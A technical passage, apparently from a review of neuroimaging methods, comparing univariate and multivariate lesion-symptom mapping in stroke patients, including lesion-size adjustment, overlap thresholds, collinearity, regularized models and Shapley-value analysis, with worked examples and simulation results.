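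The likely reason is that a general measure of language depends on many regions. A larger left-hemisphere stroke damages more of them, so total damage is a fair measure of the impairment. One of Thye and Mirman's analyses linked overall severity to about 160,000 voxels, spread over much of the middle cerebral territory, and speech recognition to 1,500, mostly in the part of the temporal lobe that first receives sound. Removing the effect of lesion size from the severity scores would therefore remove much of the effect the analysis is meant to detect. The same correction is less likely to hide a small region that lesions of many sizes can damage.

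Sperber (2022), in *The strange role of brain lesion size in cognitive neuropsychology*, uses causal inference theory to reach a similar position. Controlling for a variable is justified only if one knows how it relates to the cause and the effect. He argues that no general account of how lesion size, lesion location and deficits affect one another is possible, so adjusting for size helps in some situations but cannot be a standard precaution. This view is more cautious than the one he and Karnath took in 2017. The example of region C supports it, because the right choice there depended on a fact that was not in the data.

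Some studies, such as *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia*, avoid the choice by publishing both maps, which shows readers how much the result depends on the adjustment. But a cluster that appears in both maps may still be in the wrong place, because both small and large strokes can destroy a critical site together with its irrelevant neighbour.

Researchers can also analyse only patients with small lesions. This narrows the range of lesion sizes and removes much of the collateral damage, but Sperber notes in the thesis that it leaves even fewer patients with damage at each voxel.

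### Requiring a minimum number of damaged patients

A minimum-overlap threshold excludes voxels where too few patients have damage for a reliable test. If only two patients have damage at a voxel, the software can still compute a t-statistic, but one of them may have scored badly for an unrelated reason, which would be enough to make the voxel look important. The threshold also reduces the number of tests, which makes the correction for multiple testing less severe. There is no agreed minimum. Some studies require three, five or ten patients, and others require a share of the sample, such as 5% or 10%.

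In large samples, a percentage threshold can exclude voxels that could be tested reliably. Xu and colleagues give the example of a study with 10,000 patients, in which a 5% rule would discard voxels damaged in almost 500 of them, far more than enough for a reliable test. A fixed minimum number of patients makes more sense if the purpose is to exclude unreliable tests.

The greater risk is that the threshold excludes the critical tissue. The patients who have damage there remain in the analysis, along with their deficits, and so does the other tissue that their strokes destroyed. That tissue can then reach significance with no competition from the true site. Moore and colleagues measured how often this happens:

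| Voxels tested | Analyses with a significant result | Significant maps that touch the target | Average share of target covered | Significant voxels outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged in at least one patient | 87.7% | 99.8% | 69.8% | 94.0% |
| Damaged in at least 10 patients | 71.1% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 97.9% |
| Damaged in at least 10% of patients | 41.2% | 22.2% | 5.3% | 98.5% |

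Under the 10% rule, more than three quarters of the statistically significant maps missed the target completely and would point readers to the wrong tissue.

Moore and colleagues were surprised that using no threshold worked best, since Sperber and Karnath had found that a threshold improved accuracy. The results are easier to reconcile because the two studies measured accuracy differently, and the later one included targets in rarely damaged tissue. A threshold would exclude that tissue, so every such target counted as a failure when one was used. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the 10% rule may suit samples of fewer than 50 patients better than the larger ones they tested, because 10% of such a sample is fewer than five patients.

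Another reason to keep thresholds despite this table is that the simulated scores contained no noise, so even a voxel damaged in only one or two patients carried accurate information about the target. Real scores also reflect education, mood, fatigue and other factors. For real data, a low fixed minimum, published with a map of the tissue it excludes, is probably safer.

### Correcting for many tests

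The Bonferroni and permutation methods described earlier usually control the family-wise error rate, the probability of getting at least one false positive anywhere in the brain. False discovery rate control instead allows a small share of the significant results to be false positives.

Mirman, Landrigan and colleagues (2018), in *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping*, argue that guarding against even one false positive voxel is needlessly strict, because researchers don't draw conclusions from a single voxel. They propose a looser permutation method in which the analyst records the tenth or hundredth largest statistic from each shuffle of the scores, rather than the largest. This limits the false positives to roughly that many voxels. They tested it on the speech recognition scores of 99 people with left-hemisphere strokes. The standard method left 57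 significant voxels, almost too few to see on the map. Allowing up to 100 false positives left 1,527, mainly in the upper temporal lobe, where they expected the effect from other evidence.

False discovery rate control worked less well in small samples. Mirman and colleagues simulated deficits in 124 patients, using the percentage of a Brodmann area that each lesion had destroyed as the deficit score. In the full sample, false discovery rate control and the permutations gave nearly the same thresholds. In random subsets of 62 or 31 patients, the false discovery rate threshold was usually too lenient. In one subset of 31, that threshold implied about two false positives among the significant voxels, but in the permutations about 100 voxels could pass it by chance. Many lesion studies have samples of about this size.

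Another correction, based on cluster size, keeps only clusters larger than those that shuffled scores tend to produce. When tested, it found the right areas, but the clusters were about twice as large as the areas themselves. A significant cluster as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance, but not every voxel inside it is necessarily important.

All these methods protect only against associations that arise by chance. Shuffling the scores, for example, shows how strong an association can become when the scores don't depend on which tissue is damaged. Collateral damage produces real associations, so it is correct for them to be significant.

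Moore and colleagues set the false discovery rate at 5%, yet 98.5% of the significant voxels under that correction lay outside the target. Most of these were presumably genuine associations produced by collateral damage, which the 5% limit does not cover. The share outside the target was 97.4% with the Bonferroni correction and 90.8% with permutation testing. Permutation testing gave the smallest maps, on average less than a fifth the size of the false discovery rate maps, but they covered slightly less of the target.

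A stricter threshold can therefore make a map more precise, but only if the critical tissue is more strongly associated with the deficit than its neighbours are. In the earlier example, the ability depended on area A and not on area B, yet the chi-squared statistic was 37.5 for each half of A and 81.5 for B. A threshold of 28 keeps all three regions, while a threshold of 40 removes both halves of A and leaves only B on the map. Inoue and colleagues likewise found that neither false discovery rate control nor a cluster-based correction reduced the displacement in their simulations.

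Finally, Moore and colleagues combined the options that had performed best separately. They used only CT scans, included strokes anywhere in the brain, analysed graded scores, applied direct control for lesion size, used permutation testing, and set no minimum overlap. Of these analyses, 83.5% gave a significant result, and almost all of the significant maps touched the target. The significant maps covered 68% of the target on average, but 84% of their significant voxels were outside it. Since Moore and colleagues chose and evaluated the combination using the same simulations, it may do somewhat worse on other patients. It also had the advantage that the simulated deficits were noiseless and each depended on one compact site.

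## What multivariate models can and cannot separate

Even with an adjustment for lesion size or a stricter threshold, a univariate analysis tests each voxel separately. A multivariate model includes damage at all voxels or regions at once, so the weight for one region reflects what damage there adds after accounting for damage to the others. In the example of areas A and B, this is enough to give the right answer.

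In that example, 20 patients have damage to A1 and B, 20 to A2 and B, five to B alone, and 55 elsewhere. Damage to either half of A causes the deficit, and damage to B has no effect. Let $y$ be 1 for patients with the deficit and 0 for the rest, and fit one regression to all three regions:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{A1}+\beta_2x_{A2}+\beta_Bx_B$$

The 55 patients with damage elsewhere have no deficit, so $\beta_0$ must be 0. The five with damage to B alone have no deficit either, so $\beta_B$ must also be 0. The other 40 all have the deficit, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ must both be 1. Only these weights fit every patient exactly. Separate tests on the same patients ranked B far above both halves of A.

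### Collinearity and identifiability

The regression clears B only because of the five patients with damage to B alone. Without them, everyone with damage to B also has damage to exactly one half of A, so $x_B=x_{A1}+x_{A2}$ in all 95 remaining patients. The data then require only that $\beta_1+\beta_B=1$ and $\beta_2+\beta_B=1$. For any number $c$, the weights

$$\beta_1=\beta_2=1-c,\qquad \beta_B=c$$

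fit perfectly. Setting $c=0$ gives the truth, $c=1$ blames B alone, and $c=-1$ implies that damage to B protects against the deficit. Ten times as many patients with the same kinds of lesion would leave all these answers equally good.

Predictors are collinear when one of them equals, or nearly equals, a weighted sum of the others. An effect is identifiable if enough data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. In the 95 patients, the separate effects of A1, A2 and B are not identifiable, but the combined effect of damage to A1 and B is, because $\beta_1+\beta_B$ equals 1 whatever the value of $c$. All the models therefore make the same predictions for the kinds of patient in the sample. Their predictions differ for a patient with damage to B alone, but the sample contains no such patient.

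Collinearity is usually a matter of degree. With all five patients back in the sample, the standard error of B's weight is 2.3 times what it would be if damage to B were unrelated to damage in A. With only one such patient, the ratio is 4.9, and one bad score from that person could make B look critical. The square of this ratio is the variance inflation factor, here 5.4 and about 24. Statisticians often treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning. Sperber and Umarova point out that researchers with a handful of collinear clinical variables would consider regression unsuitable for estimating their separate effects. They see no reason to be more lenient with brain scans, where a few dozen principal components almost completely account for damage at more than 900,000 voxels.

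Voxel-based models also must estimate far more weights than there are patients. Mah and colleagues had 90,469 voxels and 581 patients. In a linear model with these numbers, an analyst could change the weights in at least 89,888 independent ways without altering the prediction for any patient, so the data alone would not determine the map even if strokes damaged the brain at random. Every multivariate method therefore needs an additional rule for choosing among the sets of weights that fit the data.

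### How the methods choose among equally good fits

Many methods add a penalty that favours small weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which tends to spread the weight over correlated predictors. The lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of predictors. The 95-patient example shows what each penalty does when the data cannot decide:

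| Rule for choosing among perfect fits | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both penalties favour B because one weight on B can replace two weights on the halves of A. The lasso solution is the simplest, but it is completely wrong. Returning the five patients to the sample helps only if the penalty is light. Under a heavy lasso penalty, the model still keeps B and drops both halves of A.

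Mah and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates patients with a deficit from those without. It gives each voxel a weight and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The widest gap corresponds to the smallest sum of squared weights, so in the 95 patients B would get twice the weight of either half of A. The setting $C$ determines how heavily errors count. With a high $C$, the five patients with damage to B alone would force B's weight to zero, but with a low $C$ the model could misclassify them.

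Support vector regression, which Zhang and colleagues introduced to lesion mapping in 2014, predicts a graded score and ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. It usually compares whole lesions instead of adding up voxels, on the assumption that patients with similar lesions should have similar scores. This lets the model represent curved relationships and interactions, but its weights no longer correspond to individual voxels, so researchers have to project them back onto the brain. Pombo and colleagues note that nobody has measured the spatial bias of the approximation usually used for this projection.

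To decide which weights are large enough to report, researchers shuffle the scores and refit the model many times. *Post-stroke sensory hypersensitivity* (2025), for example, used 2,000 shuffles and fixed the two main settings in advance to avoid overfitting. Pombo and colleagues stress that the resulting p-value concerns the model's weights. It does not test whether a voxel is irrelevant to the deficit, so region B's weight could still be significant.

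Pustina and colleagues (2018) proposed sparse canonical correlation analysis. For a single test score, it finds the voxel weights $w$ that maximize the correlation between the weighted damage $Xw$ and the score, while limiting how many voxels can have a nonzero weight. Researchers try several limits and keep the one whose weights best predict the scores of patients left out of the fitting. The method therefore assumes that a compact set of voxels can explain the deficit. In the 95 patients, weighting B alone would give a perfect correlation with the fewest regions.

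Another approach keeps the regression stable by combining voxels that strokes damage together into components, rather than choosing between them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, regressed language and cognitive scores on lesion components extracted from 70 patients. But if a component contains both critical and irrelevant tissue, the regression cannot show which is which. In the 95-patient example, using all the components and converting the result back into regional weights would give 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, the same as with the squared penalty.

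Results still depend on the selection rule when the predictors are components. When Zhao and colleagues tested components one at a time, scores for processing speech sounds correlated with two components in the temporal lobe. In stepwise regression, one of these stayed in the model, but a frontal component replaced the other.

Researchers sometimes discuss Bayes factor mapping alongside these methods, but it tests each voxel separately. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian lesion-deficit inference with Bayes factor mapping*, calculated how much more probable the scores were if damage at a voxel mattered than if it did not. A Bayes factor below 1/3 counts as moderate evidence against an effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide. But the calculation does not include damage elsewhere, so collateral damage can produce very strong evidence for an effect at an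 irrelevant voxel.

One study tested Bayes factors on simulated deficits using the lesions of 300 patients. In samples of 100, the method found false evidence of an effect at 19.5% of the irrelevant voxels. Adjusting for lesion size reduced this to 11.2%, and adjusting only at voxels that already showed evidence of an effect reduced it to 6.5%. The standard voxel-by-voxel test with permutation correction still produced fewer false findings. Bayes factors are therefore more useful for distinguishing tissue that probably doesn't matter from tissue with too little data than for separating correlated voxels.

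Pombo and colleagues built the most elaborate model of the group, a neural network called a variational autoencoder. It learns to compress lesions and deficits into a small set of hidden variables and to reconstruct both from those variables. One part of the network reproduces the lesion, and another produces a map of critical tissue whose overlap with the lesion predicts the deficit. The researchers average many such maps to get the final one and choose its cut-off using separate patients. Because the model learns how strokes damage the brain as well as how patients score, it can use lesion patterns that a model trained only to predict deficits would ignore.

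But knowing that strokes destroy two areas together does not show which area matters. In the 95 patients, every value of $c$ makes the observed lesions and deficits equally probable. The network's structure and penalties would have to determine the value of $c$, as the simpler penalties do.

### What happened when researchers tested the methods

The first comparison strongly favoured multivariate models. Mah and colleagues reused their simulated deficits in spatial neglect, which depended on Brodmann areas 39 and 44, and picture naming, which depended on areas 37 and 38. In both examples, the univariate map had been centred outside the two critical areas. They trained the support vector machine on 556 patients, tested it on the other 25, and repeated this 17 times. It detected 80% of the simulated deficits in the neglect example and 86% in the naming example, and correctly identified at least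 95% of unaffected patients in both. The voxels with the largest weights fell mainly in the two critical areas.

This shows that the lesions contained information that the separate tests missed. It is weaker evidence that multivariate maps are accurate in general, because it covers only two pairs of areas and does not include a measure of how far the new maps were from the truth. The displacement for picture naming was much smaller but still present. Mah and colleagues describe the method as "not a panacea" and expect it to need hundreds or thousands of patients. They also warn that success with two critical areas may not extend to deficits that depend on more.

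Zhao and colleagues tested the same two pairs, along with areas 37 and 38 separately, in their smaller sample. They compared univariate mapping, sparse canonical correlation and regression on lesion components, and none was clearly best. When they applied a strict threshold to the univariate map or kept the same number of voxels in both maps, sparse canonical correlation gave nearly the same results as univariate mapping. When the deficit depended on two areas, all three methods marked a large region outside them. The two studies differed in both sample and method, so either could explain the difference in results.

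Other simulations also found little advantage in multivariate methods. Sperber, Wiesen and Karnath (2019) found that maps from support vector regression shifted along the arterial territories about as much as univariate maps. They concluded that the method needs at least 100 patients and a correction for multiple comparisons. According to Moore and colleagues, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) compared several univariate and multivariate methods while varying the target, sample size, noise and lesion smoothing. Both kinds of method could produce displaced maps, and neither was consistently better. Accuracy improved with larger samples and targets, and declined with more noise.

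The 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues help explain why studies disagree. They ran 3,665 analyses with sparse canonical correlation and matched them with univariate analyses of the same patients and targets:

| | Sparse canonical correlation | Matched univariate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a significant result | 63.0% | 79.8% |
| Significant maps that touch the target | 44.2% | 52.7% |
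| Average share of target covered | 15% | 24% |
| Significant voxels outside the target | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| Dice coefficient | 0.068 | 0.025 |

The multivariate maps were more precise but missed more of the target. They would score better than univariate maps on the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, but worse on how much of the target they cover. Distance is also a poor basis for comparison, because univariate clusters are usually larger.

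The results in both columns are unimpressive, partly because Moore and colleagues had to exclude voxels damaged in few patients to keep the computation manageable. They could not combine sparse canonical correlation with the settings that worked best for univariate mapping, which raised the univariate Dice coefficient to 0.21. The table therefore compares the two approaches fairly under the same restrictions, but not at their best.

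Pombo and colleagues reported much better results with far more data, using 5,500 stroke images from 4,788 patients and 16 target networks taken from functional imaging. With 5,000 images and yes-or-no deficits, their model reached a Dice coefficient of 0.715, compared with 0.578 for support vector regression. When they trained it to model the deficits but not the lesions, its score fell to 0.628. Learning the pattern of damage therefore helped, although it could not help when collinearity is exact.

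They also varied the amount of noise and the rule linking damage to deficits, and their network still did best. But in every simulation, the deficit depended on how much of a fixed set of tissue the lesion destroyed, an assumption also built into their network. High overlap scores are easier to reach with their large targets than with the small spheres Moore and colleagues used, so the Dice coefficients from the two studies are not comparable.

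### Why modelling damage jointly is necessary but not sufficient

Nachev argues that anyone using strokes to locate a function needs a multivariate model, even if the function has a single site. He reasons that damage in one area is correlated with damage in others, and only a model that includes the other damage can remove its effects. A commentary by Karnath and Smith presented multivariate analysis as the next step in lesion research, which he thought made it sound like an optional extension for studying networks.

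Sperber argued in a 2020 article on causality and data complexity that correlated damage is a problem for every lesion-mapping method, and Sperber and Umarova develop this argument. Machine learning only finds associations that predict scores. When damage to many regions is highly correlated, several different models will fit about equally well, and a region can have a large weight even if damage to it doesn't affect the scores. On this view, a method that uses no causal information cannot reliably remove errors caused by correlated damage, however many voxels it includes.

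The two arguments are compatible up to this point, because Nachev's shows that joint modelling is necessary and Sperber's that it is not sufficient. Mah and colleagues, including Nachev, accept that some cases are insoluble with the available data, but they expect multivariate maps to converge on the true sites as samples grow, as far as the data allow. This depends on whether the missing kinds of lesion exist. If 5% of stroke patients have damage to B alone, a study of 1,000 would include about 50 of them and could easily separate B from A. But even a study of a million could not separate them if no stroke ever damages B without damaging A.

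Even where the lesions allow separation, the model must correctly describe how damage produces the deficit. Suppose we add 20 patients with damage to A1, A2 and B to the original 100. They have the same deficit as patients with damage to one half of A, since losing either half already abolishes the ability. But the regression adds the effects of damage to each region, so its best fit now gives B a weight of 0.57 and each half of A a weight of 0.29, even though the sample still includes the five patients with damage to B alone. A term for damage to both halves of A would correct this, but the researcher would have to suspect the interaction or use a method flexible enough to find it.

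Causes outside the model, such as age, can also distort the weights. Sperber and Umarova's objection is therefore right about what a regression can establish without further assumptions. But it does not justify preferring separate tests, because they need the same assumptions about outside causes and also ignore damage elsewhere in the brain.

### Large regions can hide the problem

Replacing thousands of voxels with a few large regions, as Karnath and Smith favoured, makes a multivariate model easier to fit. Nachev objected that large regions hide the error instead of removing it, and this objection applies to multivariate models too.

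This can happen with the original 100 patients if the atlas keeps A1 separate but joins A2 and B into one region, recorded as damaged or intact. Forty-five patients have damage to the joined region. All 20 who also have damage to A1 have the deficit, as do 20 of the other 25. A regression on the two regions gives the joined region a weight of 0.8 and A1 a weight of 0.2, although damage to A1 always causes the deficit. The variance inflation factor, the usual warning sign, falls from 5.4 for B to 1.4 for the joined region even though the estimates are worse.

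The joined region contains critical tissue, and a careful researcher could describe it that way. The low weight for A1 is the more serious error. The atlas puts the five patients with damage to B alone in the same group as the 20 with damage to A2, so those five can no longer show that B is irrelevant.

In *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping*, Walker, Kurteff and colleagues (2026) analysed speech fluency in 109 people with left-hemisphere strokes, and the choice of atlas affected which structures the best-predicting model included. With one atlas, the model included only the long segment of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a white matter tract. With a second, it also included the external capsule, another band of white matter. A third atlas had no separate white matter tracts, and the best model with that atlas included the posterior insula, the putamen and cortex around the motor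 areas. Fluency may depend on several of these structures.

### From simulated deficits to real ones

Sperber and Umarova tested directly whether success in simulations carries over to patients. They were responding to *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024), in which univariate methods implicated several wrong areas even when a deficit depended on a single area. The multivariate methods did considerably better.

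Sperber and Umarova used scans from 180 stroke patients and an atlas of 116 regions. They first simulated deficits that depended on damage to one region, either the precentral gyrus or the supramarginal gyrus in the parietal lobe, and added a little or a lot of random noise. They then drew 100 random samples of 120 patients and counted how often each region appeared in the results. The lasso found the correct region almost perfectly with little noise and very well with more. Univariate tests consistently marked many other regions.

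The lasso had two advantages here that it lacks in the example of A and B. The simulated deficit depended on very few regions, as the lasso assumes, and the true region was one of the 116 predictors. In the example, the critical area is split into two predictors, which makes B a simpler substitute. A simulation whose critical site crossed the boundaries between atlas regions would have been a harder test.

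Sperber and Umarova then applied the lasso to the same patients' real scores for selective attention and for copying or constructing shapes. The selected regions changed drastically from one sample to the next, even though any two samples shared 80 of their 120 patients on average. No small, stable set of regions explained either score.

The result is strong evidence against trusting a single lasso map, but it does not show that correlated damage caused the instability. Sperber and Umarova suggest that the samples may have been too small, the scores too noisy, or that real abilities may depend on many regions. Damage to white matter connections could also have caused some deficits, and regional grey matter scores would represent it poorly. Simulating a deficit that depends on many regions, with noise matched to the real scores, would help distinguish these explanations.

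Walker and colleagues handle this uncertainty by keeping many models instead of one, much as Kurteff and colleagues did for apraxia of speech. They test every combination of up to 15 candidate regions, using a regression with one weight for damage inside the combination and another for damage outside it. They keep combinations that predict the scores of left-out patients better than lesion size alone and about as well as one another.

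They tested the method on a simulated deficit that depended on one frontal and one temporal region, using real lesions and realistic noise. They generated ten sets of scores and ran the analysis with two atlases:

| | Average Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.36 |
| Best-predicting combination, first atlas | 0.28 |
| Best-predicting combination, second atlas | 0.23 |
| Most accurate combination in the set, first atlas | 0.42 |
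| Most accurate combination in the set, second atlas | 0.41 |

The combination that most closely matched the true regions never predicted best. This is a serious problem for methods that use prediction to choose their settings or final map, such as sparse canonical correlation.

Walker and colleagues needed the true answer to find the most accurate combination, so the last two rows do not show that the new method beats support vector regression in practice. Researchers studying real patients can only see how often each region appears across the set. With the first atlas, six regions appeared in more than 70% of the combinations. Five overlapped the true sites, and the sixth was next to one. These frequencies are useful evidence, but a region can also appear often because strokes usually damage it along with critical tissue.

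Repeating an analysis on many subsamples and keeping only the regions that recur has the same limitation. It removes results that depend on a few patients, but a consistent error will recur as reliably as a correct result. In the 95 patients, the lasso would select B in almost every subsample.

Researchers can look for this problem before they see any test scores, because collinearity depends only on the lesions. They can group the voxels or regions that the sample cannot separate and report each group as a single candidate site. They can also look for patients whose lesions would separate a group, either in other hospitals or among people with tumours or surgical lesions. In the example, researchers would learn more about B from five people with damage to B alone than from 500 with damage to both A and B.

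## Shapley values computed from stroke lesions

The regression on areas A and B assumed that damage to each region adds a fixed amount to the deficit, and it gave wrong results once some patients had damage to both halves of A. The Shapley value does not need that assumption. It comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of joint work fairly among players who contribute unequally. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues adapted it to damaged networks in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004) and called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. In a lesion study, the players are brain regions, and the worth of a group of players is how well a person performs when only those regions are intact.

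### The formula

Let $v(S)$ be performance when the regions in the set $S$ are intact and all the others are destroyed, so that, unlike the deficit scores used so far, higher values are better. Imagine a brain in which all $N$ regions have been destroyed, and restore them one at a time in some order $R$. If $S_i(R)$ is the set of regions restored before region $i$, then restoring $i$ changes performance by $v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-v(S_i(R))$. The Shapley value of region $i$ is the average of this change over all $N!$ possible orders:

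$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-v(S_i(R))\big]$$

In the running example, the ability needs both A1 and A2, so $v$ is 1 when both are intact and 0 otherwise. A1, A2 and B can be restored in six orders. Restoring A1 brings the ability back in the three orders where it comes after A2 and changes nothing in the other three, so A1 gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, A2 gets 1/2 and B gets 0. The method can handle patients with damage to both halves of A, because $v$ can take any value for any combination of regions.

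The values always add up to the difference between performance with everything intact and performance with everything destroyed. A region gets a negative value if restoring it tends to make performance worse. Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, cite a theorem that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total so that the shares add up to it, interchangeable regions get equal shares, and a region's share never falls when its contributions rise. This is a good reason to choose the Shapley value once $v$ is known, but the theorem doesn't show how to find $v$.

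### Most lesion patterns never occur

The full calculation needs a value of $v$ for every combination of intact and destroyed regions. With $N$ regions there are $2^N$ combinations, which is 256 for eight regions and about 2.2 trillion for 41. Researchers can switch off any combination of parts in an artificial network and measure the result, but stroke data include only the combinations that strokes produce.

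In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) divided each hemisphere into eight large regions and classed each region as damaged or intact, using the lesions of 148 patients with recent strokes. The patients had only 37 distinct patterns of damage on the left and 40 on the right, out of 256 possible patterns on each side.

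Researchers train a predictor on the patients they have, use it to predict a score for each missing pattern, and apply the formula to the predictions. If there are too many regions to list every pattern, they average over a random sample of orders instead.

A very small example shows why the predictor matters so much. Suppose that a function depends on A alone, and that strokes always destroy A and B together. Patients then reveal only two values, $v=0$ with neither area intact and $v=1$ with both intact. With two regions, the formula reduces to

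$$\gamma_A=\tfrac12\big[1+v(A)-v(B)\big],\qquad \gamma_B=\tfrac12\big[1+v(B)-v(A)\big]$$

where $v(A)$ is performance with only A intact and $v(B)$ is performance with only B intact. Both shares depend on two numbers that nobody has observed.

| Predicted $v(A)$ | Predicted $v(B)$ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row fits every patient, and the arithmetic in each one is correct. The two areas would also get equal shares if the function needed both of them or if either were enough, so equal shares would not show how the areas work together.

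The type of predictor determines which row the analyst gets. A lightly penalized ridge regression gives identical predictors equal weights and therefore equal shares. A regression tree splits patients on one region at a time, so it uses only one of two identical columns and gives that region all the credit. As with the lasso, resampling the patients would not expose the error. If the tree always uses whichever region comes first in the file, the confidence interval will have zero width even when the answer is wrong.

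Partial overlap causes trouble too. In the original 100 patients, five had damage to B alone, and they were enough for the regression to clear B. They are not enough here. No patient has damage to A1 alone, to A2 alone, or to both halves of A, so the predictor has to guess what happens in those cases. Three different rules fit all 100 patients:

| The ability survives if | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
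| Both halves of A are intact (the truth) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Any two of the three regions are intact | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B is intact, or both halves of A are | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The regression excluded the false rules only because it assumed that the effects of damage are additive. A method that allows any interaction between regions can exclude them only if the data also include patients who have lost part of A but kept B.

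Game theorists have studied games with missing values. In *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, Černý (2022) calls it "hardly satisfactory" that many models ignore the unknown values or replace them with zero. *A Partially Defined Game with Costs* (2024) describes Willson's generalized Shapley value, which uses only the groups whose worth is known. This avoids guessing, but it could not single out A in the two-area example, because the known values do not distinguish A from B. Reporting the range of shares consistent with the patients' data would probably be more informative. If performance lies between 0 and 1, A's share in the two-area example could be anything from 0 to 1. In the 100 patients, B's share could be anything from 0 to 2/3, assuming that destroying all three regions abolishes the ability.

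### How much the predictor changes the answer

The 2016 study by Zavaglia and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters in real data. They predicted patients' scores, which ranged from 0 to 21, on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a standard measure of stroke severity. They trained one support vector machine on the percentage of each region that was damaged and another on whether each region counted as damaged or intact.

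| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 3 points, trained on percentages | 57% | 52% |
| Predictions within 3 points, trained on damaged or intact | 54% | 53% |
| Same test with shuffled scores | 36% | 34% |
| Rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values | −0.21 | −0.05 |

The two predictors were about equally accurate, but their rankings of the regions did not agree. Correlations across eight regions are imprecise, and agreement rose to 0.81 on the left and 0.46 on the right when Zavaglia and colleagues used a support vector machine that allows curved relationships. But they had no good reason, based on prediction accuracy, to prefer one ranking over another. Replacing the full calculation with 100 random orders of the regions hardly changed the ranking, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, so most of the uncertainty comes from the numbers that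 go into the formula. Zavaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of settings is subjective.

If the predictor barely distinguishes one lesion pattern from another, every region's share also moves closer to the average. Ofir-Geva and colleagues had this problem in a study of 107 patients with arm weakness after a stroke. Their predictor explained 7.2% of the variation in movement scores after left-hemisphere strokes and 13.1% after right-hemisphere strokes. They increased the differences between shares with a correction that assumes only a few regions matter. That may be true of arm movement, but it is one of the things a lesion study is supposed to find out.

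They also tested the method on simulated deficits that depended equally on three of 26 regions. It found 73% of the critical regions with the left-hemisphere lesions and 75% with the right. It wrongly marked 15% of the other regions on the left and 10% on the right. With 23 irrelevant regions, even these error rates mean that an average map would mark about three false regions on the left and two on the right, alongside about two correct ones.

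### The 2024 validation study

The most favourable evidence comes from Zavaglia and colleagues (2024), who divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas and used the same 581 patients as Mah and colleagues. They simulated deficits that depended on one area, for each of the 41 areas, and deficits that depended on two areas, for 50 pairs.

Damage was either graded or binary. In the graded version, an area's contribution was the proportion of it left intact. In the binary version, an area counted as damaged if its loss exceeded the median among patients with any damage there. Pairs of areas could interact in three ways:

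| | Graded score, from the intact proportions $x$ and $y$ | Binary score is normal when |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | $xy$ | both areas are intact |
| Redundancy | $(x+y)/2$ | at least one area is intact |
| Mutual inhibition | $2xy/(x^2+y^2)$ | both areas are intact or both are damaged |

They compared four methods. Two were univariate: a rank correlation between damage to each area and the score, and a region-level version of VLSM with a Bonferroni correction. The other two first trained a predictor, a regression tree in most of the simulations. Multi-area pattern prediction removes one area at a time from the predictor's inputs and measures how much the prediction error grows. The Shapley method uses the predictor to fill in missing lesion patterns, then averages each area's contribution over a sample of orderings of the areas.

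Accuracy was the share of the 41 areas that a method classified correctly as critical or irrelevant. Zavaglia and colleagues also calculated what percentage of the total credit went to irrelevant areas. Each cell below gives accuracy first and misplaced credit second, for the simulations without noise:

| Simulated deficit | Univariate mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley method |
|---|---|---|---|
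| One area, binary | 48%, 88% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| One area, graded | 46%, 87% | 96%, 2% | 95%, 7% |
| Binary synergy | 35%, 86% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Binary redundancy | 47%, 86% | 98%, 1% | 93%, 12% |
| Binary mutual inhibition | 47%, 85% | 95%, 1% | 95%, 7% |
| Graded synergy | 33%, 87% | 53%, 8% | 59%, 18% |
| Graded redundancy | 33%, 87% | 52%, 9% | 64%, 19% |
| Graded mutual inhibition | 45%, 89% | 79%, 17% | 94%, 21% |

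The rank correlation was less accurate than univariate mapping in every row. With one binary area, an accuracy of 48% means that univariate mapping implicated about 21 areas unrelated to the deficit.

Zavaglia and colleagues also repeated the univariate mapping after removing the effect of lesion size from the scores. For one binary area, this raised accuracy from 48% to 71% and reduced misplaced credit from 88% to 26%. For one graded area, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, but misplaced credit fell only from 87% to 83%. These results fit the earlier evidence that how much the correction helps depends on the deficit.

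The Shapley method's 59% accuracy for graded synergy understates its performance, because any nonzero credit to an irrelevant area counted as an error in these simulations. About half of the irrelevant areas received some credit, but together they received only 18% of the total. A researcher who looked at the largest values would usually be looking in the right place. The same is true of graded redundancy between areas 39 and 44, the pair that Mah and colleagues used to imitate spatial neglect. The Shapley method's accuracy there was 33%, barely better than the 29% for univariate mapping, but it misplaced only 20% of the credit, while univariate mapping misplaced 89%.

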